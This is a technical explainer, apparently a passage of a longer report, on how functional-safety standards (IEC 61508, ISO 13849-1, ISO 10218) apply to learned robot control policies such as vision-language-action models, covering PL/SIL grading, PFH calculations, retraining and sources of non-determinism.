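# Safety assurance of learned robot control policies under functional-safety standards

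## What is functional safety, and what is a learned robot control policy?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective control functions working correctly. These functions include stopping a press when someone opens its guard and halting a robot arm when a person approaches. International standards set out how engineers show that these functions will work. Committees wrote the standards with controllers in mind that engineers first specify and then program.

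A learned robot control policy is a program, usually a neural network, that is trained on data to turn sensor readings into motion. No one specifies in advance what it should do for each camera image. Manufacturers have begun to try such policies on factory floors, where someone has to show that the robot is safe near people using methods that assume a specification exists.

In an example production cell, a six-axis arm bolted to the floor loads parts at 60 cycles an hour. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot actions, sets the arm's motion ten times a second. A worker sometimes steps close, perhaps to pick up a dropped part. A laser scanner sweeps the area around the arm, and when it detects a person, a safety controller (a computer built only for protective functions) stops the arm with a signal that does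 not pass through the VLA.

### Hazards, safety functions and failures

Most of the terms come from IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats the definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which in the cell is mainly the moving arm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety here means freedom from intolerable risk, so some risk always remains, and how much is tolerable depends on the context and the state of the art.

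Designers reduce risk in a fixed order of preference. They first change the design, for instance by choosing a lighter arm or removing a gap that could trap a hand. They then add guards and protective devices, and finally warnings and instructions. Functional safety belongs to the second step, and the scanner and its stop are a clear example. A rounded casing also makes the arm safer, but it is a design change rather than functional safety.

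A safety function brings a machine into a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event. In the cell, a safety function might stop the arm before a person who enters the scanned zone can reach it, and then hold it still. The safe state here is a standstill, as it is for most machines, though a robot that balances on two legs is an exception. The program that sets where the arm puts the parts is not a safety function, and nobody has to grade it as one unless a safety function depends on it.

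Safety functions can fail in two ways. A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance, as when a relay contact welds shut or a transistor burns out. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate from records of many relays. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design or in a procedure, and only changing that design or procedure removes it. For example, if a technician enters the wrong coordinates for the scanner's zone, every cell with that configuration has the same blind spot. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, functional safety was mostly about random hardware failures before programmable systems, and attention moved to systematic failures as software took over safety functions. An error that a neural network picks up in training is also systematic.

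### PFH, PL and SIL

The usual measure of how dependable a safety function is, such as the scanner stop, is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from acting when needed. If the scanner stops the arm for no reason, that is a safe failure.

Two grading schemes rest on PFH. ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard, has five performance levels (PL), from a to e. IDEC, a maker of safety components, quotes the definition: a PL specifies the ability of safety-related control parts to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions". IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the PL bands, and IEC 61508 sets the SIL bands for functions that have to act often or continuously. Side by side, with the frequencies converted into years of non-stop running per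 dangerous failure, they look like this:

| PFH (per hour) | PL | SIL | Average years of running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴ | a | – | 1.1 to 11 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 11 to 38 |
| 10⁻⁶ up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 38 to 114 |
| 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 114 to 1,140 |
| 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ | – | 4 | 11,400 to 114,000 |

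The 2011 edition of the robot standard made PL d, a PFH from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the default for a robot's safety functions. These figures are easier to understand for a fleet than for a single machine. A thousand cells that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulate six million hours, so at PL d their scanner stops would have between 0.6 and 6 dangerous failures a year in total. A failure can hurt someone only if a person enters the cell before anyone finds the fault.

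A safety function is a chain of devices, and engineers add up the devices' PFH values, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains. If the scanner contributes 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the arm's stopping circuit 2 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the PL d band. More than two thirds of that comes from the stopping circuit, so a better scanner would do little to lower the total.

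The designer can mostly determine the scanner's own grade from its device type. IEC 61496-1, the standard for scanners, light curtains and similar devices, ties each type to a SIL and a PL. *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015), from DGUV, the German accident insurers, sets out these relationships. Safety laser scanners are usually type 3, which corresponds to PL d.

A PL requires more than a low PFH. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* list the other requirements: the structure of the circuit (in five categories, B and 1 to 4), the quality of the components, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and protection against a single cause disabling two channels. An engineer can therefore convert a PL to a SIL, but not a SIL to a PL. PFH covers only random hardware failures. The standards address systematic failures by prescribing working practices, such as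 reviews, testing and controlled changes, which do not produce a failure frequency.

Whether PFH is the right measure depends on the demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act. A reference poster from Prelectronics sets the threshold at one demand a year. Below that, engineers use the probability that the function fails when called on. At SIL 2, this probability is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, according to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024). This measure suits a relief valve in a chemical plant. A worker in the example cell will step close far more often than once a year, so PFH applies.

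### How the standards fit together

Machinery standards come in three types. A type-A standard covers general principles for all machines, a type-B standard covers one aspect of safety or one kind of protective device across many machines, and a type-C standard covers one kind of machine. IEC 61508 is not specific to machinery, so it falls outside this scheme. Other industries have their own functional-safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61511 for process plants.

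| Standard | What it covers | In the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 (type A) | Risk assessment and risk reduction for any machine | Finding the hazards of the arm, gripper and parts |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general | The design of the safety controller as a product |
| ISO 13849-1 (type B) | Safety-related parts of machine control systems, graded by PL | The grade of the scanner stop |
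| IEC 62061 (type B) | The same task, graded by SIL | An alternative route to that grade |
| ISO 10218-1 (type C) | The industrial robot as its manufacturer supplies it | The arm and its controller |
| ISO 10218-2 (type C) | Robot applications and cells | The complete installation |

The third edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, appeared in February 2025. Under this standard, a type-C standard takes precedence over type-A and type-B standards where they differ, for machines built to the type-C standard. ISO 10218-1 is a type-C standard, but it still refers to ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 and one part of IEC 61508 for much of its substance.

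ISO 10218-1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine. An arm alone has no gripper, task or surroundings, so nobody can yet say how it might harm a person. The standard defines the robot as the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. The robot system adds the gripper or other tool, with its sensors. The robot application adds the workpieces, the task program and supporting machinery, and the robot cell adds the safeguards and the space they protect. The standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless when it carries foam may be dangerous when it carries a blade.

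Under these definitions, a VLA that an integrator installs to run the loading task most naturally belongs to the application, along with the task program, and so falls under Part 2. If the manufacturer built the same network into the robot's own controller, Part 1 would seem to apply. Both parts cover only workplaces closed to the public, so they exclude home robots, medical robots and service robots in shops.

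### How a learned policy works

In an ordinary cell, a technician moves the arm to a series of points and stores them, and the controller drives the arm through those points the same way every time. In the example cell, the VLA replaces the stored points. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which sensors measure the arm and its surroundings, a model uses those measurements to select an action, a controller converts the action into commands, and the motors carry them out. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats.

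Each pass through the network evaluates one function, *a* = π(*o*, *l*; θ), where *o* is the current observation (typically camera images and joint angles), *l* is the text instruction, *a* is the action, and θ is the network's parameters, which in a VLA often number in the billions. The parameters encode all of the policy's behaviour, but no single parameter corresponds to a rule such as "slow down near the fixture", so a reviewer cannot check the policy by reading them.

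The policy's output is quite low-level. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) gives motor commands, joint velocities and force or torque signals as examples. For an arm with six axes and a gripper, an action might be seven numbers: a small change for each joint and a gripper opening. Many policies output a short sequence of actions at once, so that the arm keeps moving while the network computes the next sequence. At ten actions a second, the example VLA produces 600 in each one-minute cycle, or 36,000 an hour. Conventional software supplies the commands between actions. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) used arms that expect 500 commands a second. At that rate, the software would have to supply 50 commands for each of the example VLA's actions.

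Most current policies for handling objects are first trained by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. Training then adjusts θ to bring the network's output close to the recorded commands. The simplest version minimises the sum of ‖π(*o*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ; θ) − *a*ᵢ‖² over all recorded moments *i*. This sum does not measure safety or task success, and it covers only situations in the demonstrations. A small error moves the arm to a position no demonstrator visited, where the next output is likely to be worse. Developers therefore also record recoveries from mistakes.

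Reinforcement learning, in its basic form, uses no demonstrations. The policy tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training adjusts θ to increase the expected total reward. A designer can add a penalty for collisions to the reward, which makes collisions rarer in training but does not rule them out. Because real attempts take time and can break things, much of the training takes place in simulation, and differences between the simulator and the factory become another source of error. Some developers train a policy by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning.

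Training a VLA adds a stage before either. Its developers usually begin with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, train it further on demonstrations from many robots, and then fine-tune it on the task at hand. An operator can change the task by changing the sentence that instructs the robot. Kube and colleagues class VLAs as one kind of robotic foundation model, their term for a model that adapts to varied tasks and robots with little extra engineering.

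Training and operation are separate processes. Gao and colleagues point out that new observations can change a policy's next action without changing its parameters. A manufacturer can therefore freeze the parameters θ, give them a version number and test that version. However, many VLAs draw part of their output at random, so the same images can produce different motions.

### Where learned policies stand in industry in 2026

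Kube and colleagues, two of whom work at Siemens, tried to measure how ready these models are for factories. They drew eleven general demands, such as adaptability, safety and real-time performance, from 125 papers on industrial robotics and turned them into 149 yes-or-no criteria. They searched literature up to 30 October 2025 and collected 324 models that can handle objects. The language model GPT-5.1 judged each model's paper against each criterion separately, making 48,276 judgements in total. Its instructions were to answer no unless the paper gave clear evidence.

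The best model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, a score of 0.12. Only 11 of the 324 models (3.4%) met any of the 18 criteria for safety and compliance, which include independent safety mechanisms and a safety signal that plant equipment can use. About three quarters met at least one criterion for adaptability. GPT-5.1 found relevant material on real-time reaction to risk in 81% of the papers, but rated only one model as meeting the criterion.

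To check GPT-5.1's marking, an expert independently marked three of the papers. The two agreed on 96.6% of 447 judgements, but this overstates GPT-5.1's reliability because the expert answered yes only 31 times, and a rater who always answered no would have reached 93%. GPT-5.1 answered no on 7 of those 31 judgements and yes on 8 where the expert answered no. Errors of that size would change individual scores, but they would not bring 0.12 close to a score that indicates readiness.

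The larger reservation is that a criterion may be missing only from the paper, since a laboratory paper has little reason to document a stop signal for a plant's safety system. In the example cell, the protective stop comes from the scanner and safety controller, which a paper about the VLA would not describe. A low safety score is therefore weak evidence about whether a cell built around the model could be safe, but much stronger evidence that these models come with almost no safety documentation of their own.

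Some learned policies run in production. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes a system of the same name that combines a VLA with a world model, which is a learned predictor of what an action will lead to. The paper reports that live deployment is still difficult because errors compound over long tasks and no finite dataset covers every object and layout.

Zhu and colleagues' work at a Siemens factory in Erlangen shows how much effort a single task can take. Two arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, put it into a cardboard package and press it flat. The team fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained VLA, on 2,535 recorded episodes, about ten hours of data, and dropped motions that proved hard to teach, such as shaking the bag. Success rates still "did not meet expectations". The team reports no overall rate, but its percentages for the two hardest trials are possible only if at least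 13 attempts failed in each, out of at most 30, a failure rate of at least 43%. In 65% of the failures, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product.

Success rates like these measure reliability rather than safety, since a bag in the wrong place injures nobody. But reliability can affect how often people approach the robot. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes judging industrial policies by tasks per hour and mean time between interventions, where an intervention is any event that needs outside help, such as a reset. In many cells, a person has to walk up to the arm to provide that help. If the example VLA drops a part once an hour, the worker steps into the scanned zone once an hour, and the scanner stop has to work every time.

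## How is a robot system assessed before people work beside it?

The builder of the example cell must show, before production starts, that the scanner stop will work each time the worker steps in. The work follows a set order: assess the risks, set a required level for each safety function, then design, verify and validate the functions. Where IEC 61508 applies, people with a stated degree of independence from the designers also carry out a functional safety assessment. A Siemens brochure for machine builders adds a last step, in which the manufacturer monitors the product after it goes on the market.

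### The manufacturer's part and the integrator's part

Two companies usually share this work, the robot manufacturer and the integrator. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) is mainly for the manufacturer, who designs the robot's built-in safety functions, measures its stopping time and distance by the method in a binding annex, and describes the functions and measurements in the handbook. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) is for the integrator, who builds the arm into a cell and is responsible for the whole installation, including parts made by other companies.

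Nelson Shea (2025), who chairs the ISO working group behind the revision, warned in *Warning! Explicit Content* that factories that assemble their own cells may wrongly think Part 2 does not apply to them. She argues that the requirements apply to anyone who does integration work, not only to specialist firms. By the same reasoning, a factory that fine-tunes its own VLA and loads it into the cell should take on the integrator's duties for that change.

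Much of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 states explicitly what careful readers had to infer from the 2011 edition. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, up from a few. According to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), Part 2 is three times as long as before. Both parts also gained cybersecurity requirements. Part 1 does not apply to robots made before its publication, according to ISO (2025), so a new cell may well contain an arm that meets only the old edition.

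In the European Union, following a listed standard is the usual way to show that a machine complies with the law. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts with effect from 7 September 2026, so authorities now presume that a robot cell built to them meets the legal requirements that the standards cover. This listing will be short-lived because it belongs to the Machinery Directive, which Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces on 20 January 2027. The regulation needs its own list.

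### Risk assessment and the required level

The integrator first defines the limits of the cell: its purpose, who will be near it, how far the arm can reach and how long the cell will be in service. The integrator then identifies the hazards in every phase of use, including setup, clearing jams and cleaning as well as production. ISO (2025) extends this to misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, such as a worker grabbing a dropped part without waiting for the arm to stop.

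A VLA comes with no list of motions to check for hazards, so a cautious assessor assumes the arm may go anywhere it can reach, at full speed, unless a safety function prevents it.

For each hazard that a safety function has to control, ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree for finding the required PL. The integrator decides whether the likely injury is slight or serious (meaning permanent or fatal), whether people are exposed seldom or frequently, and whether they could usually get out of the way. The example arm could kill someone and moves too fast to dodge. The worker steps in briefly about once an hour, which counts as seldom because the dividing line is one exposure every 15 minutes. The tree therefore gives PL d. If the VLA dropped a part every ten minutes, the exposure would count as frequent and the tree would give PL e. A less reliable policy can therefore raise the PL required of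 the scanner stop, even though the policy is not part of it.

Part 2 has a quicker route. Its Annex C lists safety functions and gives each a default level, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces four of them:

| Safety function | Default level |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop (a person presses a button) | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop (a protective device triggers it) | PL d or SIL 2 |
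| Enabling function (a technician holds a switch that allows motion) | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s) | PL d or SIL 2 |

The integrator can adopt the default level or justify another with a fuller risk assessment, which requires more documentation. IBF Solutions calls the annex informative, but ISO's table of contents marks it as normative, meaning binding. The emergency stop probably has the lowest default because it depends on someone noticing the danger, and it only supplements the protective stop.

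The scanner stop is a protective stop, so its default is PL d. Part 2 takes precedence over ISO 13849-1 where they differ, so PL d would still be acceptable even if someone had to pick up a dropped part every ten minutes. An assessor could fairly ask whether the committee considered such frequent visits.

### Class I and Class II robots

Part 1 sets the levels for the robot's built-in functions according to its class. A robot is Class I only if its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its tool can move at no more than 250 mm/s, and it can press with no more than 50 N. Every other robot, including the example arm, is Class II. *New standards for industrial robots* (2025), by Ferraro, Freda and Pera of Inail, Italy's workplace accident insurance institute, examines how this classification affects the integrator's work.

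These limits apply to what the hardware can do, so a robot's class does not depend on its policy, whether learned or programmed. A fast arm is still Class II if a safety function holds it to 250 mm/s. Most robots on moving bases are also Class II, because the base counts towards the mass.

The force limit is based on a University of Mainz study of pain, in which 50 N was below the onset of pain for every body area studied. Ferraro and colleagues found an ambiguity in how manufacturers should measure the force. The standard gives the minimum contact area as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another, so a force of 50 N produces a pressure of either 100 or 50 N/cm².

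A Class I robot's safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. For Class II, Part 1 keeps the 2011 requirement of PL d with category 3 (in practice, two channels) or the SIL 2 equivalent. It also adds the option of PL d or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which a single channel with automatic testing can reach.

The lower grade for Class I saves the manufacturer effort but can create work for the integrator. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a robot whose protective stop is PL b and a gripper whose stop is PL c. If one safety function needs both stops and the suppliers give no PFH values, the integrator can claim no more than PL b, the lower of the two, for that function. An integrator who needs PL d then has to add a separate safety function outside the robot or find a robot with a better stop. A small, weak arm is therefore not always the easier choice for a high-risk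 task, such as one with a dangerous tool.

### Stopping distance and collaborative use

A stop protects the worker only if it finishes in time, so the designer also has to size the scanned zone. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the edge of the zone and the hazard as *S* = *K* × *T* + *C*, where *K* is the speed at which a person approaches (1,600 mm/s for walking), *T* is the total time from detection to standstill, and *C* allows for how far someone can get past the edge before the sensor detects them. If the example cell takes half a second to stop, the worker covers 800 mm in that time, so the zone has to extend at least 800 mm plus *C* from the hazard. Arms take longer to stop when they move fast or carry a heavy load. The integrator of a VLA cell therefore has to use the longest stopping time that the hardware allows, or add a safety function that limits speed.

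The example arm stands still whenever someone is in the zone. Some cells keep the arm moving near people, and until 2025 the detailed rules for them were in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. ISO has moved most of those rules into Part 2, though Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own in due course. A collaborative application, in the new edition, is one in which the robot and a person both carry out tasks in the same safeguarded space. The robot can support this in three ways:

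- In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm directly.
- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too short. A binding annex covers the calculation.
- In power and force limiting, contact may happen, but below limits intended to prevent injury.

Ferraro and colleagues note that stopping the robot while a person is present used to count as a fourth collaborative method but no longer does. The example cell is therefore an ordinary cell with a protective stop.

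For power and force limiting, Part 2 distinguishes a hand trapped against a surface from an arm that the robot pushes aside. It sets force limits, which matter most for broad contact with the robot's body, and pressure limits, which matter most for edges and corners. The part in the gripper may well be the sharpest object in the cell. An integrator can measure the pressure from a known part, but a robot controlled by a VLA could be instructed to pick up an object whose edges no one has tested.

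### Calculating a PFH

The integrator also has to calculate whether the hardware of each safety function is dependable enough. Under ISO 13849-1, the calculation needs four inputs:

- The category describes the structure. Categories B and 1 have one channel without testing, and category 2 has one channel that the system tests automatically. Categories 3 and 4 normally have two channels, so that a single fault does not disable the function, and category 4 also has to withstand a build-up of undetected faults.
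- The mean time to dangerous failure, MTTF_D, applies to each channel.
- Diagnostic coverage, DC, is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect.
- A points score covers measures against common-cause failure, in which one event disables both channels or a channel and its test. Separate cable routes earn points, for example, and the pass mark is 65 out of 100.

Siemens' *Protective Door with Spring-loaded Interlocking with an S7-1500* (2021) applies the method to a lock that keeps a guard door shut until the machine behind it has stopped. The lock has a B10 value of 1,000,000, which is the number of operations after which 10% of a sample have failed. One failure in five is dangerous, so the figure for dangerous failures alone, B10_D, is 1,000,000 / 0.20 = 5,000,000 operations. The lock operates three times a day, or 1,095 times a year, which gives:

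MTTF_D = B10_D / (0.1 × operations per year) = 5,000,000 / (0.1 × 1,095) ≈ 45,662 years

ISO 13849-1 caps each channel's mean time to dangerous failure at 100 years for a category 2 design. Without tests, a channel at the cap would fail dangerously once in 876,000 hours on average. This is a dangerous failure rate (PFH) of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which reaches only PL c. But the controller checks the lock's position against each command, with a diagnostic coverage of at least 90%, and the design must score at least 65 points for measures against common-cause failure. With these values, the standard's table gives a PFH of 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is about twice the 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ one would expect if the tests caught 90% of dangerous failures, because the testing equipment can fail too.

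The safety controller and its output module each add 2.00 × 10⁻⁹, which brings the total to 2.33 × 10⁻⁷, or PL d. A Class II robot function with this total would also be below the new limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ and would not need a second channel.

Siemens then assessed the same lock under IEC 62061, which does not apply the 100-year cap, and got a PFH of 2.50 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 900 times lower. The grade was still SIL 2, the counterpart of PL d, because IEC 62061 also limits the grade based on structure. Since the two results for one lock differ so much, a PFH is better read as a score under a particular set of rules than as a forecast of how often the lock will fail.

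Designs with two channels reach much lower values. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, reproduce Siemens's reference figures for an emergency stop on a conventional machine, as a comparison for a humanoid that has no such figures for its own stop:

| Subsystem | Hardware | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
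| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Input module, safety controller, output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors (heavy-duty switches) that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The evaluation figure is the sum of 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ from the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ each from the controller and the output module. The ISO 13849-1 total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of non-stop running. This is below the PL e band, but it counts as PL e because there is no higher grade. The IEC 62061 total is in the SIL 3 band. The example cell's scanner stop has a dangerous failure rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about 40 times the ISO 13849-1 total but still meets PL d.

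The fivefold difference for the contactors comes almost entirely from different assumptions about common-cause failure. Once a design has its 65 points, the ISO 13849-1 tables assume that about 2% of dangerous failures affect both channels. Ding and colleagues report that the IEC 62061 calculation used a more cautious 10%. Two monitored contactors are so unlikely to fail independently at the same time that common-cause failures make up nearly all of the result.

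### Verification, validation and independent assessment

Verification checks the design against its specification. For the scanner stop, an engineer confirms that the calculated PFH meets PL d, that the wiring matches the drawings, and that the safety program meets the specification. Validation checks whether the finished function protects people in this cell.

ISO 13849-2 sets out validation by analysis and by testing. In the analysis, an engineer goes through a list of possible faults, such as a broken wire or a welded contact, and works out what each would do. The standard lets the engineer exclude a fault if there is a good enough reason, as Siemens does for breakage of the door lock's mechanism. A wrong exclusion is serious because neither the calculation nor the tests will then cover the fault.

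In the tests, technicians trigger the function in every operating mode and introduce faults. They might disconnect one of the scanner's two output wires, then check that the arm stops and will not restart until someone repairs the wire. Part 2 also requires checks of the safety functions' parameter settings. In the example cell, a technician would walk up to the arm from several sides to confirm that the scanned zone matches its position on the drawing. This would reveal wrong coordinates, which the PFH does not reflect.

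Siemens notes in another worked example that the person who validates a function is responsible for its PL or SIL. ISO 13849-2 recommends that this person not be the function's designer, though a colleague of the designer is acceptable.

The functional safety assessment in IEC 61508-1 is stricter. It is a judgement, based on evidence from the whole development process, of whether the system achieves functional safety. In the 2010 edition, the assessor's required independence depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 requires at least an independent person, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where there are two options, the more independent one is needed if the technology is novel, the design is complex or there is a lack of experience with similar designs. Voting on a third edition closed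 on 13 November 2026, and it is close to publication. According to IEC (2026), it adds requirements on levels of independence for assurance activities in general and more detailed requirements on people's competence.

In the example cell, most of this assessment happens before the integrator is involved. The maker of the safety controller has it assessed as a product, usually by a certification body, and the integrator relies on the certificate.

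### Modification and retraining

An assessment is valid only for the cell that the assessor examined. IEC 61508-1 requires an impact analysis before anyone changes a safety-related system. If the change can affect functional safety, the team returns to the earliest phase it affects and repeats every later phase. ISO 10218-1 requires manufacturers to tell integrators which tests to run after a hardware or software change "that can affect the safety-related functions" (quoted in Ferraro et al.).

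EU law has a higher threshold. Under Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, a physical or digital modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

None of these rules depends on how large the change is. Moving the scanner by 20 cm means the scanner stop must be reassessed, while a complete rewrite of a production program may leave every safety function unchanged.

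A policy retrained every three weeks goes through about 17 versions a year. With an ordinary program, an engineer can compare two versions and show that only one stored point has moved. Retraining can alter all of a VLA's parameters at once, so the impact analysis has to work from the outside instead, by asking which assumptions in the risk assessment depended on the old version. For the example cell, with two limiting functions added, it might look like this:

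| Assumption in the risk assessment | What keeps it true | Work after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stays below a set speed | A safety function that limits speed | None, because the limit applies to any policy |
| The arm stays inside a set space | A safety function that limits position | None, for the same reason |
| The gripper holds only the intended parts | The policy's training and its instruction | Test again |
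| The worker steps in about once an hour | The policy's reliability | Measure again in a trial run |

Safety functions that limit the arm are therefore more useful in a cell with a learned policy than in a conventional one, because each removes an item from the list for all 17 versions. The remaining items need a written procedure with pass criteria, fixed before the first retraining. Otherwise, the people who want the new version in production will decide every three weeks whether it is similar enough to the last one.

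Assessment takes much more work if a safety function depends on the learned component, for example if a network detects people in the camera images and triggers the stop. Each retraining then replaces safety-related software, so the function needs validation again before the cell restarts. If each validation took two weeks, 17 retrainings a year would require 34 weeks of validation. The practical choices are to freeze such a network or to retrain it rarely.

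An operator can change what the example cell does by typing a new instruction, without any retraining. "Load the blades" may be well within the VLA's abilities but outside the intended use that the integrator assessed. The integrator can deal with this by offering operators a fixed menu of assessed instructions and treating each addition to the menu as a modification.

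## Which assumptions in the standards does a learned controller break?

The assumption usually named is determinism, meaning that a controller always gives the same output for the same input. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* that AI perception is "inherently probabilistic" while industrial standards require deterministic behaviour. Sharif (2026), whose company sells safety software for robots, calls AI behaviour "inherently stochastic" in *Rethinking robotic safety*. But engineers use "non-deterministic" for at least four different things, and they can switch some of them off.

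### What "non-deterministic" can mean

The most literal meaning is random sampling inside the policy. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, which include many VLAs, start from a list of random numbers (the noise) and refine it in several steps into a sequence of actions. With the noise written as *z*, the policy becomes *a* = π(*o*, *l*, *z*; θ). Patil, Biza and colleagues point out in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) that the starting noise is the only source of randomness when the policy uses the now standard refinement method.

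Fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes a whole run repeatable from start-up, but the noise still changes from one action to the next, so the arm may respond differently to the same image five minutes later. Using one constant *z* for every action is stricter, because it makes the policy a fixed function of the images and the instruction. This need not reduce performance, since Patil and colleagues searched for good constants and beat ordinary sampling in 46 of 51 tasks. They note that nearby values of *z* can lead to substantially different actions, so the chosen constant should go under the same version number as θ.

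Parallel hardware is another source of variation. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the order depends on the chip and the routine the software selects. Repeated runs on one device typically match, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two generations of GPU may well add in different orders.

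*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in six image generators, some of which use the same diffusion and flow methods as VLAs. With the prompt and seed fixed, every exact replay was identical to the last bit. Batching the same request with others changed the image in nearly every case, and using a different type of GPU had an effect of similar size. A computer inside the example cell would handle one observation at a time, so batching would arise only if the policy ran elsewhere, such as on one server shared by twenty cells.

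Engineers can remove this variation too, with some effort. *DiFR* (2025) describes GPU routines that give the same result for any batch, as long as the model, software and device stay the same. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested small image classifiers on Raspberry Pi computers. With ordinary floating-point numbers, switching the software back end changed all 1,000 outputs but never the predicted label. After they converted the network's arithmetic to 8-bit integers, the outputs were identical on every device and back end. Storing only the weights as 8-bit integers is not enough. One of Conde and colleagues' generators did that, and batching still changed all 100 of its images.

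No setting removes a learned controller's sharp sensitivity to small changes in its input. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports simulations in which learned policies controlled walking and running bodies from starting states only 10⁻⁴ apart, and the motions diverged exponentially. An arm bolted to the floor probably diverges less, because a walking body is inherently unstable. But the inputs in a real cell change constantly. Two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels contain 301,056 numbers, and camera noise alone changes many of them between frames. So even if the example VLA always gives the same output for the same input, it may almost never receive the same input twice.

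This makes repeatability hard to observe on a real robot. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) reports 1,340 scored attempts in which learned policies controlled a small arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. When the same trained model was tested twice on the same ten ball positions, the number of successes differed by two on average. Random sampling, changes in the light and small errors in placing the balls by hand could all contribute, and we can't separate their effects using the success counts.

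Finally, behaviour changes when the parameters change. Freezing them prevents this during operation, and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 allows learning during operation only for AI that cannot affect a safety function. Retraining is harder to deal with. It can be repeatable in a narrow sense, as in *GzDRL* (2026), where five training runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced identical parameters. But a manufacturer retrains to get a different policy, and even incidental choices such as the seed can matter a great deal. Cowling trained two models of one type on the same 100 demonstrations with different seeds. One succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 0 of 20.

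### Omron's argument and the reply

*Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* is a white paper from Omron, which makes industrial robots and safety components. One of the paper's two authors sits on ISO and IEC committees for robot safety. Redundant systems detect faults by giving two channels the same input. If the outputs differ, one channel must have failed. Omron argues that this test does not work for AI, because two healthy channels might also disagree. Engineers also cannot easily look for the fault inside a neural network, since they do not usually diagnose its hidden layers. The paper concludes that a robot system with AI in its autonomous control cannot be evaluated as deterministic, and therefore cannot count among the safety-related parts of a control system.

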